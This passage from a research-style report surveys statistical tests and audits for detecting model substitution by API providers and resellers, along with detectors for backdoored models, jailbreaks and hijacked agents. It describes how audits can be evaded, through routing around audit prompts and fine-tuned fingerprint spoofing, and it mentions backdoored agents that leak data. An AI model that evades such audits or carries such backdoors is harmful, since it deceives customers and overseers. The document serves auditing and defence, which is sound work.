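2. Score every answer by its log-rank. For each token, find its place in the trusted copy's list of likely next tokens, take the logarithm, and average over the answer.
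3. Compute r, the share of the 100 reference answers that score lower than the API's answer. If some have the same score, count a random fraction of them as lower.
4. Repeat with other prompts and test whether the values of r are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

An answer whose three words the trusted copy ranks first, second and tenth has a log-rank of (0 + 0.69 + 2.30)/3, or about 1. If the API serves the same model, its answer is equally likely to fall anywhere among the reference answers, so r is uniform. If a substitute tends to produce words to which the claimed model assigns lower probability, r will often be close to 1.

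The test for evenness is the Cramér–von Mises statistic. With the n values sorted from lowest to highest, it is

ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − r₍ᵢ₎]²

For four prompts, evenly spread values would be 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Values of 0.15, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90 give ω² = 0.02. Values of 0.70, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95 give ω² = 0.61, which is above the usual 5% threshold of about 0.46.

Zhu and colleagues' test needs only one answer per prompt, so the auditor can use ordinary prompts. They took theirs from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The MMD test sends each prompt several times, and a provider that notices the repetition can send those requests to the genuine model and everyone else's to the substitute. A hundred different questions from real users are much harder to recognise as an audit.

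Zhu and colleagues compared the two tests by averaging each test's power over all substitution shares from 0 to 100%. A test that flagged 5% of providers at random would have an average power of 0.05.

| Substitute | RUT | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
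| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |

RUT did better than MMD on all three 4-bit models, but neither test was very useful for detecting 8-bit weights. RUT scored between 0.86 and 0.90 at detecting hidden system prompts that made a model comply with harmful requests, while MMD scored between 0.75 and 0.82.

Each test in the comparison got 100 API requests, but RUT used 10,000 answers from the trusted copy, while the MMD test used 100 and covered only ten prompts. Some of RUT's advantage may therefore come from generating more answers locally, which takes little compute for a small model but a lot for a large one.

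RUT is also less sensitive to harmless differences in formatting and hardware. One provider's API dropped the space at the start of each answer from Mistral 7B, which shifted every character by one place. The MMD test flagged the endpoint in every trial. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, MMD flagged it in 21% of trials, close to RUT's 19%. They also ran the same models on two kinds of chip. At a nominal false-positive rate of 5%, MMD flagged a difference in 8–14% of trials and RUT in 6–9%.

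Because RUT averages over prompts, it is also less sensitive when only some answers come from a substitute model. If that share is ρ, the distribution of r moves away from uniform by only ρ times as much as under full substitution, and Zhu and colleagues show that the number of prompts needed to detect the substitution grows with the inverse square of that distance. They did not test a provider that knows the method and reroutes prompts likely to produce unusual ranks.

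### Style, benchmarks and log-probabilities

Simpler checks do worse than these tests, at least against quantisation. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell an original model's text from that of its 8-bit version, using 10,000 training samples per version. Accuracy was between 48% and 52% for all four models tested, which is about chance. Earlier work had reported about 98% accuracy when the same approach was used to tell different models apart, so a model and its quantised copy apparently lack the differences in style that separate model families.

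Asking a model to identify itself reveals at most its family and developer. Models correctly answered questions about their size or precision less than 5% of the time. A provider can also add a hidden instruction such as "You are LLaMA", which usually overrides the model's original answer, although some models occasionally contradicted the instruction.

Benchmark scores often barely change when a provider swaps a model for its 8-bit version. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and its 8-bit version scored 77.8%. On a set of difficult science questions, the 8-bit version scored higher, at 33.2% against 29.6%. Some scores changed more, such as that of the smaller Llama 3 8B on a mathematics benchmark, which fell from 20.4% to 15.2%. But a provider that does not disclose its temperature setting can blame a low score on it, and one that recognises well-known benchmark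 questions can send them to the genuine model.

Cai and colleagues also tested MMD against random substitution with 8-bit weights. For the smaller models, power stayed below 0.2 even when the substitute answered every request. For the 70-billion-parameter models, power started higher but fell to about 0.05 when the substitute answered 20% of requests. This fits the dilution formula, since a 20% share leaves 4% of the squared MMD.

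They consider log-probabilities the strongest evidence available without special hardware, because small changes in the weights can shift them even when the chosen words stay the same. But their experiment compares honest setups with one another and gives no detection rate. It found visible differences between chips and between software versions within the first 20 tokens. Such differences also make an exact comparison of text fail. None of the answers to 100 prompts were identical between the commercial APIs and the local copies, even with the most likely token chosen at every step.

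### Counting unusual answers

A substitute model may give individual answers that the claimed model would be very unlikely to give. *API-TAIL* describes a test that looks for these answers instead of comparing averages. The auditor needs the claimed model's weights but only needs text from the API.

For each token of an answer, the auditor computes its surprisal, s = −log p, where p is the probability that the claimed model gives it. The average surprisal at that position is the entropy H, and its variance is σ². The score of the whole answer is

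z = Σ (s − H) / √(Σ σ²)

Suppose the claimed model gives three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 at every position. Their surprisals are 1, 2 and 2 bits, so the entropy is 1.5 bits and the variance is 0.25. A 16-token answer that uses the most likely token half the time scores 0, while an answer of the same length that never uses that token scores 16 × 0.5 / √(16 × 0.25) = 4. The claimed model would write an answer without that token about once in 65,000 attempts.

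An honest provider that samples at a higher temperature would also get high scores, because all its answers would be a little surprising. The auditor therefore recomputes the scores at many temperatures and picks the one where they sum to nearly zero. This removes a shift that affects every answer. A few answers from another model should still stand out, so the auditor counts the answers that score above 3.

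The threshold for that count has to allow for the different ways honest providers configure a model. The auditor runs the claimed model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, with different temperatures, precisions, default system prompts and penalties for repeating words. For each configuration, the auditor finds the count that only 5% of honest audits exceed, then uses the highest of these counts as the threshold. In the experiments, the threshold was between 5 and 8 answers out of 200. If a provider substitutes another model for 10% of answers, about 20 of the 200 come from the substitute, so the test can detect the substitution even if most of those 20 look ordinary.

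The experiments covered two claimed models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B. Answers were limited to 30 tokens at a fixed temperature or 400 tokens at the provider's default settings. The table gives the power to detect a 10% substitution with 200 requests.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from a third-party provider | 0.33 | 0.69 |
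| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer | 0.42 | 0.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.73 | 1.00 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The three settings with power below 0.69 all involved Qwen3.6-27B, which is the previous release of the claimed model and has the same size. With long answers from the developer's own platform, the test rarely detected this substitute even when it handled a quarter of 400 requests (power 0.07).

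The low false-positive rate on the 26 honest endpoints, at most 6.9%, depends on which configurations are in the pool. Without configurations that penalise repetition, the test would have flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint 27% of the time on short answers. The 26 also exclude ten endpoints that used 4-bit weights, ignored the temperature setting or added their own system prompt. The test flagged some of these much more often.

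Versions of RUT and MMD with thresholds set on the same pool of configurations had no power against a 10% substitution on short answers. The wider null hypothesis raises their thresholds, and dilution weakens their signal. API-TAIL avoids much of this problem by fitting the temperature first. Without that step, its power fell to zero in three of the four combinations of model and answer length.

However, the mixtures in these experiments were artificial. They combined the substitute's answers from real APIs with answers from a local copy of the claimed model run with default settings. A real provider might combine substitution with unusual settings. The experiments also tested substitute shares only up to 25%. If the provider replaced the model completely, the substitute's answers alone would determine the fitted temperature, which might hide some of the difference.

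An audit of 200 requests cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one graphics processor.

### When nobody outside has the weights

RUT and API-TAIL require running the claimed model, so they don't work for closed models such as Claude and GPT. A customer who buys access to one through a relay (a company that resells other companies' APIs) can only compare the relay's answers with those of the developer's official API.

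*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test that uses five simple prompts, each asking for a choice from a fixed set, such as a number, letter or colour. Models have strong preferences in these choices, and the preferences differ between models. The auditor collects 1,000 answers per prompt from the official API and stores their frequencies, then sends each prompt to the relay 50 times.

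For each prompt, Pearson's chi-squared test compares the two sets of frequencies. Like squared MMD for a fixed list of answers, it adds up squared differences, but it divides each one by the expected count, so an answer that the claimed model rarely gives carries more weight. The test then combines the five p-values:

T = (1/5) Σ tan[π(0.5 − pⱼ)]

p = 0.5 − arctan(T)/π

This means one informative prompt can produce a low combined p-value even when the others are uninformative. If one p-value is 0.001 and the other four are 0.5, those four contribute nothing to T, and the combined p-value is 0.005.

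Miao and colleagues tested all 240 ways of replacing one of 16 models with another, running 1,000 audits for each. Most replacements gave an average p-value between 0.001 and 0.0001. Even the hardest substitution to detect, Tencent's Hy3 in place of GLM-5.3, averaged about 0.005. For four claimed models that they examined more closely, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct. However, only one of the 16 serving models in each case was the claimed model, so the false-positive rate could still have been almost 8%.

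Some models often failed the test after a minor change, such as a neutral system prompt or a slightly different temperature. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed at least 69% of the time under every minor change, but DeepSeek Flash almost never passed when the relay constrained the style or format of the answers. A rejection is therefore weak evidence of substitution unless the auditor knows that the relay forwards requests unchanged.

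The auditor can also estimate the share of requests the relay substitutes by finding the mixture of stored frequencies that best fits the relay's answers. In simulations of an even mixture, the typical error was about 6 percentage points with 50 answers per prompt and 3 points with 200. The detection experiments covered only complete substitution, so they do not measure how often the test would detect a relay that swaps one request in ten.

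| | MMD | RUT | API-TAIL | Relay test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs the claimed model's weights | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| API requests in the main experiments | 250 | 100 | 200 | 250 |
| Requests per prompt | 10 | 1 | 1 | 50 |
| Main weakness | Dilution | 8-bit weights | Close relatives of the model | Changed settings |

The relay test costs only 0.3 to 4.8 cents per audit once the reference answers exist, but a relay could easily detect it. A relay that receives the same request for a random colour 50 times can send it to the genuine model. Miao and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and leave it to future work.

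A second endpoint is also a less certain reference than a set of weights. When Zhang and colleagues compared providers that claimed to serve the same model, their test flagged 14 of 15 pairs, which they attribute to differences in quantisation and low-level software. An auditor who took one provider as the standard would have accused nearly all the others. *KBF* (2026) reduces the problem by collecting reference answers through one fixed provider and disabling automatic rerouting to others. The reference also goes out of date whenever the developer updates the model. If the suspect is the developer, there is no other official endpoint, so customers can only compare the API's current outputs with its earlier ones.

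### Hardware attestation

A provider willing to cooperate can use attestation to give direct evidence of which model is running. The provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, a part of a processor that isolates a program from the rest of the machine and from the people who operate it. The hardware computes and signs a hash of the software and the model's weights, a short code that would change if anyone altered them. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the one published for the genuine model. Attestation involves no sampling, so it detects a quantised copy as easily as a completely different model, and dilution makes no difference as long as every answer must come from the attested program.

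Cai and colleagues measured how much the protected environment slows Llama 3 8B on an Nvidia H100 chip. With one request at a time, output fell from 117 to 99 tokens per second, or 15%. With 64 simultaneous requests, which is closer to how a provider works, total output fell by only 3%, from 971 to 943 tokens per second, though the wait for the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds.

Purely mathematical proofs of correct computation wouldn't require trusting the chip, but they are far slower. Gao and colleagues cite a 2022 system that took 41 minutes to prove a single prediction by a small image classifier.

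Attestation requires customers to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider. It also requires software that outsiders can inspect, since they can't tell what an unknown program does from its hash. For a closed model, the developer would have to publish the hash, and customers would learn only that the weights match it. A relay that does not run the model cannot attest to it and would have to pass on evidence from the company that does. The main obstacle, according to Cai and colleagues, is that providers have to adopt the technology, and a provider that substitutes models to save money has little reason to do so.

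## Wrappers, resellers and partial substitution in real services

A company that resells access to a model can change the answers without replacing the model entirely. It might add its own instructions before the customer's text, block some answers, or send only certain requests to another model. Any of these makes the answers differ from the official ones, so a customer who detects a difference still has to work out what caused it.

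Let P(y|x) again be the probability that the claimed model gives the answer y to the prompt x. If a wrapper adds a hidden prompt h, customers receive answers with probability P(y|h,x). Suppose h tells the model to begin every answer by thanking the customer. A test that compares text position by position will correctly reject the hypothesis that the API follows P(y|x), but the auditor would be wrong to conclude that the company had replaced the model.

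*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the second round of an audit, one reseller's version of Claude Opus 5 refused 29 of 135 harmless questions, while the official API refused one. Once refusals were excluded, the audit no longer detected a difference in accuracy. A filter applied after the model had written its answer could produce this pattern, but so could a hidden prompt that made the model more cautious.

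A router chooses a model for each request. The earlier formula for partial substitution assumed that it sends a random share ρ of requests to a substitute with the distribution R. A real router may base the choice on the request itself, which gives

Q(y|x) = (1 − ρ(x))P(y|x) + ρ(x)R(y|x)

If the substitution probability ρ(x) is 1 for programming requests and 0 for everything else, an audit without programming questions gets only genuine answers, however many it collects. Substitution is then a local anomaly, much like a backdoor whose trigger is the routing rule.

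### Tool choices as evidence

Many language models can call tools, such as a function that adds an event to a calendar. *AgentProv* describes a test that compares which tools a model chooses instead of the text of its answers. In one of the test's 20 tasks, the auditor asks the model to schedule a meeting and offers four calendar tools with different names but identical descriptions. A model tends to choose some of these tools consistently more often than others. The auditor gives each task 50 times to the API and 50 times to a trusted reference, shuffling the order of the tools, and then compares the frequencies of the choices with an MMD test. The 1,000 requests to the API typically cost less than a dollar.

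An instruction to be polite can change many words in an answer, but there is no obvious reason for it to change which calendar tool the model picks. The experiments tested this on five small models by adding one of three system prompts without changing the weights: a single space, a sentence telling the model to be helpful, or about 50 tokens of customer-service instructions. In the 15 combinations of model and prompt, Model Equality Testing wrongly reported a different model 10 times, RUT 8 times and the tool-choice test once. With only the single space added, Model Equality Testing rejected three of the five models.

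A hidden prompt about tools can still change tool choices. When the prompt told the models how an agent should call its tools, the tool-choice test wrongly rejected two of the six models.

The same study compared the three tests on nine endpoints available through OpenRouter. Providers report how many tokens each request contained, and an auditor can compare that count with the number of tokens the auditor sent. A constant surplus in the reported count suggests that the provider added something to each request.

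| Endpoint | Extra tokens | Model Equality Testing | RUT | *AgentProv* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25 | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 7 | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1 | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |
| Qwen3 14B | 1 | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |
| Llama 3 8B | 1 | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None found | Accepted | Rejected | Accepted |
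| Qwen3 8B | None found | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |
| Gemma 3 4B | None found | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| Mistral Nemo | None found | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected |

Model Equality Testing rejected all five endpoints that showed signs of a hidden prompt, and RUT rejected four of them. These rejections don't prove substitution, because the controlled experiment produced such rejections with unchanged weights.

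The surpluses don't prove that hidden prompts were responsible. Three of the five are a single token, which might be a formatting marker rather than an instruction. Model Equality Testing also rejected three of the four endpoints with no surplus. Its one acceptance was in that group, but an acceptance placed at random would fall there 44% of the time.

Quantisation could also explain some of the disagreements. In a separate experiment with two models, all three tests accepted the 8-bit versions. Both text-based tests rejected the two 4-bit versions, but the tool-choice test rejected only one, so it is less sensitive to some real changes in the weights as well as to changes in the prompt. Nobody outside the providers knows what the nine endpoints were running, so the comparison can't show which test was right about any of them.

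### Three audits of resellers

In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang and colleagues studied what they call shadow APIs. These services resell proprietary models, often in countries where the developers don't offer them, without documenting where the answers come from. The researchers found 17 such services used in 187 academic papers. Between September and December 2025, they audited 24 endpoints, covering eight models at each of three services.

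To identify the models, they used LLMmap, which sends each endpoint a fixed set of questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. For 11 of the 24 endpoints, the closest match was not the advertised model. Two endpoints sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4-9B, an open model with only 9 billion parameters.

The services did not disclose their real models, so Zhang and colleagues measured LLMmap's errors on six endpoints they had set up themselves, three serving the claimed model and three serving another. LLMmap wrongly reported a substitution in 3% of decisions and missed a real one in 5%. At the 3% rate, testing 24 endpoints that serve the claimed model would produce less than one false report on average.

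The error rate may be higher for real resellers, which can add prompts or change settings. In the hidden-prompt experiment, a version of LLMmap adapted for two-sample testing wrongly flagged 3 of 15 cases. Some of the 11 mismatches may also be identification errors. One service's GPT-4o-mini most resembled GPT-4o, and another's GPT-5-mini most resembled GPT-5, but a reseller has little financial reason to supply a larger model than the customer paid for. Identification error is a less convincing explanation for GPT-5 and GLM-4-9B.

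Gemini 2.5 Flash shows the opposite problem, in which an endpoint passes an identity check but gives much worse answers. Its fingerprint was correct at all three services, yet its accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 83.8% through Google's own API. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the services may have used the genuine model but disabled or restricted its reasoning to save money.

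Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, audited ten gateways, which are services that offer many companies' models through one API. They first trained a classifier for each of 24 models on answers from the official APIs, using features such as whether the final answer was correct, the number of reasoning steps and the formatting. On new answers from the official APIs, the classifiers' average F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, was 0.968 out of 1. The researchers could not measure the classifiers' accuracy on the gateways' answers, because they did not know which models had produced them.

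Each gateway answered 55 prompts five times for every model tested. The classifier labelled 97.1% of official GPT-5 answers as GPT-5. For the nine gateways that offered GPT-5, the share ranged from 13.1% to 97.1%.

It is tempting to convert these figures into shares of substituted requests. If the classifier recognises a share a of genuine answers and a share b of the substitute's, it will recognise

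(1 − ρ)a + ρb

of the mixture. One gateway scored 48% on GPT-5. With a = 97.1% and b = 0, this implies that the gateway substituted about 51% of requests. But a complete substitution with b = 48% would give the same score. A hidden prompt that changed the format of the answers could also lower a, so the gateway might have substituted nothing.

Lin and colleagues also measured how much response times varied, using the standard deviation divided by the mean. A router that switches between fast and slow models should increase this ratio. For mathematics questions sent to GPT-4o, the ratio was 0.63 on the official API and 1.10 at the gateway with the lowest recognition rate. But it was also 0.92 at a gateway where the classifier recognised 93% of answers as GPT-4o. Busy servers and retries after errors can produce the same variation, so response times are weak evidence on their own.

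Wu and colleagues tested whether 20 resellers of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both gave customers answers as accurate as the official ones. They did not try to identify the models behind the resellers. For each of the two models, they chose 25 questions that it usually answered correctly and that cheaper models often got wrong. They asked each question five times and compared the share of correct answers with the official API's.

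In the first round, they flagged seven of the ten cheaper resellers and two of the ten that charged the official price or more. This difference could be due to chance (p = 0.07). In the worst case, a reseller's "Claude Opus 5" answered 41% of the questions correctly, while the official model answered all of them correctly.

Wu and colleagues could not inspect the resellers' systems, so they tested their method on simulated mixtures of official answers and answers from known substitutes. The table shows how often the method flagged a mixture.

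| Claimed model | Substitute | 10% substituted | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 94% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Luna | 0% | 4% | 78% | 100% |

These rates are probably optimistic, because Wu and colleagues chose the questions using answers from the same substitute models. Even at these rates, a reseller could replace a quarter of Astra's answers with answers from Luna, a cheaper related model, and almost always avoid being flagged.

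They repeated the audit 11 to 18 days later for 35 combinations of reseller and model. Nine were flagged both times, seven only once and 19 never. Some of the seven had differences close to the threshold, but one reseller's results changed sharply. Its version of Astra went from slightly more accurate than the official model to 25 percentage points less accurate. According to some of its answers, the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded and the 2026 Super Bowl had not yet been played, although other answers to the same questions were correct.

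Within-input variance measures this inconsistency. If a model always answers a question correctly, the variance of its score (1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one) is zero. If a quarter of the requests go to an older model that always answers incorrectly, the variance is 0.25 × 0.75, or about 0.19. The pattern is consistent with a router that sends some requests to an older model, but it does not identify that model or rule out other causes.

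Token counts again suggested hidden prompts. For identical requests, five resellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API. Two of them reported 4,416 tokens for a question that the official API counted as 36. All five were among the six resellers with at least one flagged model in both rounds, so long hidden prompts may explain some of the loss of accuracy. The resellers could instead have inflated the counts without adding any text. Wu and colleagues confirmed from account balances that one of the five charged for the extra tokens.

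### Mixed routing and forged fingerprints

Some identification methods are designed to detect mixtures of models directly. According to Wu and colleagues, IRIS compares an API's responses with profiles of known models and can detect substitution even if only some requests go to another model. A substitute without a profile may be hard to identify.

A test designed for complete substitution can miss a large partial one. *AgentProv* detected the substitution when GPT-4o-mini replaced GPT-4o on 60% of requests, but not on 50%. When GPT-5.4-mini replaced GPT-5.4, the test succeeded at 70% but failed at 60%. A provider could therefore save money by using the smaller model for about half its requests and still pass.

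A provider can also try to make the substitute imitate the claimed model. Wu and colleagues cite an attack called GhostPrint, which fine-tunes a weaker model to reproduce a stronger one's fingerprint. *AgentProv* built on 2026 research into fingerprint spoofing in subscription services and tested a similar attack on tool choices. The experiment trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on the choices a 7-billion-parameter one made in 48 tasks. The smaller model passed the test on those tasks (p = 1.00) but failed it on 12 new ones (p = 0.013).

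Merely instructing a substitute to imitate the claimed model did not work, even when the prompt included examples of that model's tool choices. With those examples, GPT-4o-mini was further from GPT-4o than with no instructions.

An auditor can therefore make spoofing harder by keeping some questions private and replacing them regularly. However, the fine-tuning experiment covered only one pair of small models, and a provider that trained on thousands of varied tasks might produce an imitation that also works on new tasks.

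### Claude's answers under other names

Resellers usually claim to offer a well-known model but may supply a cheaper one. Moonshot, by contrast, allegedly passed off Claude's answers as Kimi's, and Anthropic made a similar allegation against DeepSeek in its report of 10 September 2026. The companies' responses in the table come from Bloomberg's reporting, which 林 summarises.

| | Moonshot | DeepSeek |
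|---|---|---|
| Customer requests forwarded | Almost 300,000 in one ten-day period | No figure given |
| Accounts used for forwarding | 5,380, which Anthropic calls fraudulent | No figure given |
| Model that answered | Mostly Claude Opus | Claude Opus |
| All exchanges attributed to the company | Over 23 million from May to July | Over 12.1 million in 14 days in July |
| Response to Bloomberg | Declined to comment | No reply to a query outside office hours |

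The totals in the fourth row also include exchanges used for distillation, so they don't measure how many customers received answers from Claude. The Chinese commerce ministry denied the distillation charges before Anthropic's report came out, so its denial did not cover the forwarding.

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek looked for particular strings in incoming requests to recognise customers using coding tools such as Claude Code or OpenCode, and forwarded requests from some of them. This is a router whose ρ(x) depends on the request. An auditor who sent ordinary questions through DeepSeek's API would probably have missed the forwarding, and one who used a coding tool from an account DeepSeek had not selected might have missed it too.

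Anthropic supports its claims by describing what the requests contained. One Moonshot customer, probably linked to the Chinese military, asked Kimi to analyse surveillance footage of a person in Chengdu. A DeepSeek customer was working with data from a Russian defence agency, and the forwarded requests exposed working credentials for a government database. If these descriptions are accurate, they are good evidence that customer requests reached Claude. But Anthropic published no logs and did not explain how it linked the accounts to the two companies.

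Anthropic also did not explain how it knows that customers received Claude's answers. A request in its records does not by itself show where the answer went. Anthropic says that conversations from Xiaomi's customers also reached Claude, but that it found no sign that those customers received Claude's answers.

A DeepSeek customer who suspected in July that Claude was answering could have seen the answers but not where they came from. An answer that sounds like Claude, or even names Claude as its source, is weak evidence that Claude wrote it. The companies' own models may also sound like Claude if, as Anthropic alleges, both companies trained them on Claude's answers.

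A statistical test could help if the company had published the weights of the model it claimed to serve. 林 notes that outsiders can test a model themselves if its weights are published, but that only the service's architecture and processing records can confirm where its online answers come from. A rejection by RUT, for instance, might mean that DeepSeek was running a newer version or had added a hidden prompt. To argue that the answers came from Claude, the auditor would also need to show that they matched Claude's distribution better than that of a model distilled from Claude.

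Matching records from the customer and Anthropic would be much stronger evidence. Suppose a customer includes a random 20-character code in a request to Kimi and saves the answer. If an independent examiner finds the same code and the identical answer in Anthropic's logs from the same moment, another explanation is unlikely. Even if two separate runs of Claude had an 80% chance of agreeing on each successive token, they would produce the same 100-token answer only about twice in ten billion attempts (0.8¹⁰⁰).

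The examiner could do the same with old conversations if the customer had saved them and Anthropic had kept its logs. A distinctive request would work as well as a random code. Finding no match would be weaker evidence than finding one, because both companies allegedly forwarded only some of their customers' requests.

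## How far reported detection rates can be trusted

A published detection rate is measured on one collection of models or inputs, with one set of attacks and one choice of settings. Later users will face other conditions, and the rate may be much lower there even if the idea behind the detector is sound.

### When bad cases are rare

Researchers often test a detector on collections where about half the cases are bad. If bad cases are much rarer in use, most of the cases that even an accurate detector flags can be clean.

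Suppose one model in 1,000 on a download site has a backdoor, and a detector has a power of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Out of 100,000 models, 100 have a backdoor, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 5% of the 99,900 clean models, which is 4,995. Only 95 of the 5,090 flagged models, or about 2%, actually have a backdoor. In general, if π is the share of bad cases, β the power and α the false-positive rate, the share of flagged cases that are bad is

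πβ / [πβ + (1 − π)α]

When few of the tested cases are real, lowering the false-positive rate increases the share of alarms that are correct far more than raising detection power does. Detecting every real case would leave that share at about 2%, but cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%.

A second detector with the same error rates would raise the 2% to about 27% if its errors were independent of the first detector's. They may not be, because the same peculiarity of a clean model can lead both detectors to flag it wrongly.

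The same detector is much more useful where cheating is common. If a third of API resellers substituted models, about 90% of those it flagged would be guilty.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) measured how the rarity of attacks affects false alerts in a related problem, detecting when an attacker has taken control of an AI agent (a language model that acts through software tools). One detector had an AUROC of 0.879 and a threshold meant to catch 80% of attacks. With attacks in 2% of runs, it raised 12.2 false alerts for every true one. With attacks in 0.1% of runs, only 0.4% of its alerts would be correct. The mix of harmless runs mattered as much as the rarity of attacks, so a false-positive rate measured on one company's traffic may not hold for another's.

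### Small samples

If a detector flags none of n clean models, its false-positive rate isn't necessarily zero. At 95% confidence, the rate could be as high as the p that solves

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

because any higher rate would produce at least one false alarm in more than 95% of such experiments.

| Clean models tested, none flagged | Highest false-positive rate at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
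| 6 | 39% |
| 27 | 10.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

For larger samples, the limit is roughly 3/n. Lelle's adapter study used four clean adapters, so it falls in the top row. A screening service for the download site needs a false-positive rate of about 0.1% and would have to test nearly 3,000 clean models to confirm that rate.

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) gave a language model a one-page summary of how fine-tuning had changed another model's weights. In a small experiment, the reviewing model flagged all nine backdoored updates and none of the 27 clean ones. With so few samples, the true false-positive rate could be as high as 10.5% and the true detection rate as low as 72% (one-sided 95% confidence bounds). The study's main experiment produced 12 false positives and 7 false negatives.

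Testing many inputs can't make up for testing few models. Sending 10,000 pictures to each of four clean models provides a lot of evidence about those four but very little about a fifth. The calculation of how well the result generalizes also assumes that the models are independent, but researchers often fine-tune all of them from one original.

### Repeated tests

An auditor who tests an honest API every week with a 5% false-positive rate has a 93% chance (1 − 0.95⁵²) of at least one false alarm within a year. The average number of false alarms is 2.6.

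The auditor could bring the yearly risk of a false alarm down to 5% by lowering the weekly false-positive rate to about 0.1%, but each test would then need more queries to keep its power. Acting only after alarms in two consecutive weeks would lower the yearly risk to about 11%, but the auditor would then miss a substitution that lasts only a few days. The betting test of Richter and colleagues needs neither adjustment, because its 5% limit on false alarms covers the entire series of checks.

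These figures assume that the weekly results are independent, which they are not if the auditor compares each week's answers with the same stored reference answers. An unrepresentative reference set can cause false alarms week after week, and the auditor may mistake the repeated alarms for confirmation.

### What AUROC leaves out

AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. Suppose 5% of clean models score higher than every backdoored model, and the other 95% score lower than every backdoored model. A random backdoored model then outscores a random clean one 95% of the time, so the AUROC is 0.95. But any threshold that flags a backdoored model also flags that 5% of clean models, so the power is zero at a false-positive rate of 1%. If the scores of clean and backdoored models instead followed normal distributions with equal variance, an AUROC of 0.95 would mean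 50% power at the same false-positive rate.

*Beyond AUROC* (2026) gives a real example of this. It studies detectors that look for jailbreaks in a model's internal activity by comparing new prompts with a bank of reference examples. For one kind of jailbreak against a Mistral model, the detection rate at the 5% operating point ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on which examples the experimenters happened to draw for the bank. The overall AUROC, which covered several kinds of jailbreak, changed relatively little, so a reader who saw only that number could not tell that the detector might miss one attack completely.

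*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) gives a reasonable argument for preferring AUROC, which is that a defender who removes poisoned data can't easily set a threshold that catches exactly 95% of it. This is true, but the defender still has to choose some threshold, and AUROC doesn't measure how well they will choose it.

Even good detection may not make a model safe. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, studied an attack that changes only the labels of training images. With 3% of CIFAR-10's labels changed, the trigger worked on 99.7% of images from the source class. Dey and Islam deleted the examples that each detector flagged, retrained the classifier, and measured how often the trigger still worked. On two of four class pairs, an existing method called Confident Learning had a higher AUROC than their own audit,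 but the trigger still worked more than twice as often after retraining with Confident Learning as it did with their audit.

Ties can also spoil the top of a ranking. One of their detectors counts how many of an image's 20 nearest neighbours have a different label, so its score has only 21 possible values. For one pair of classes, 396 of the 50,000 training images tied for most suspicious, so a defender can't use the score to decide which of these to delete first.

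### Other models and other training recipes

A detector developed on one model can become fitted to that model's behavior and then fail on another. *Cross-LLM Generalization of Behavioral Backdoor Detection in AI Agent Supply Chains* (Sanna, 2025) tested this with agents built on six language models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 4 Maverick. The data were 1,198 records of agent runs, half of them normal and half with simulated backdoors. In some of the backdoored runs, malicious examples in the agent's instructions taught it to leak data. In others, the agent's tools secretly copied the data they handled.

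Sanna described each record with 51 numbers, such as the average delay between steps, the standard deviation of output sizes and the entropy of tool choices. For each of six language models, Sanna trained a classifier on 160 records and tested it on 40 further records from each of the six. Accuracy averaged 92.7% when the training and test records came from the same model, and 49.2%, no better than chance, when they came from different models. The best of the 30 pairings of different models, between two OpenAI models, reached 54.0%.

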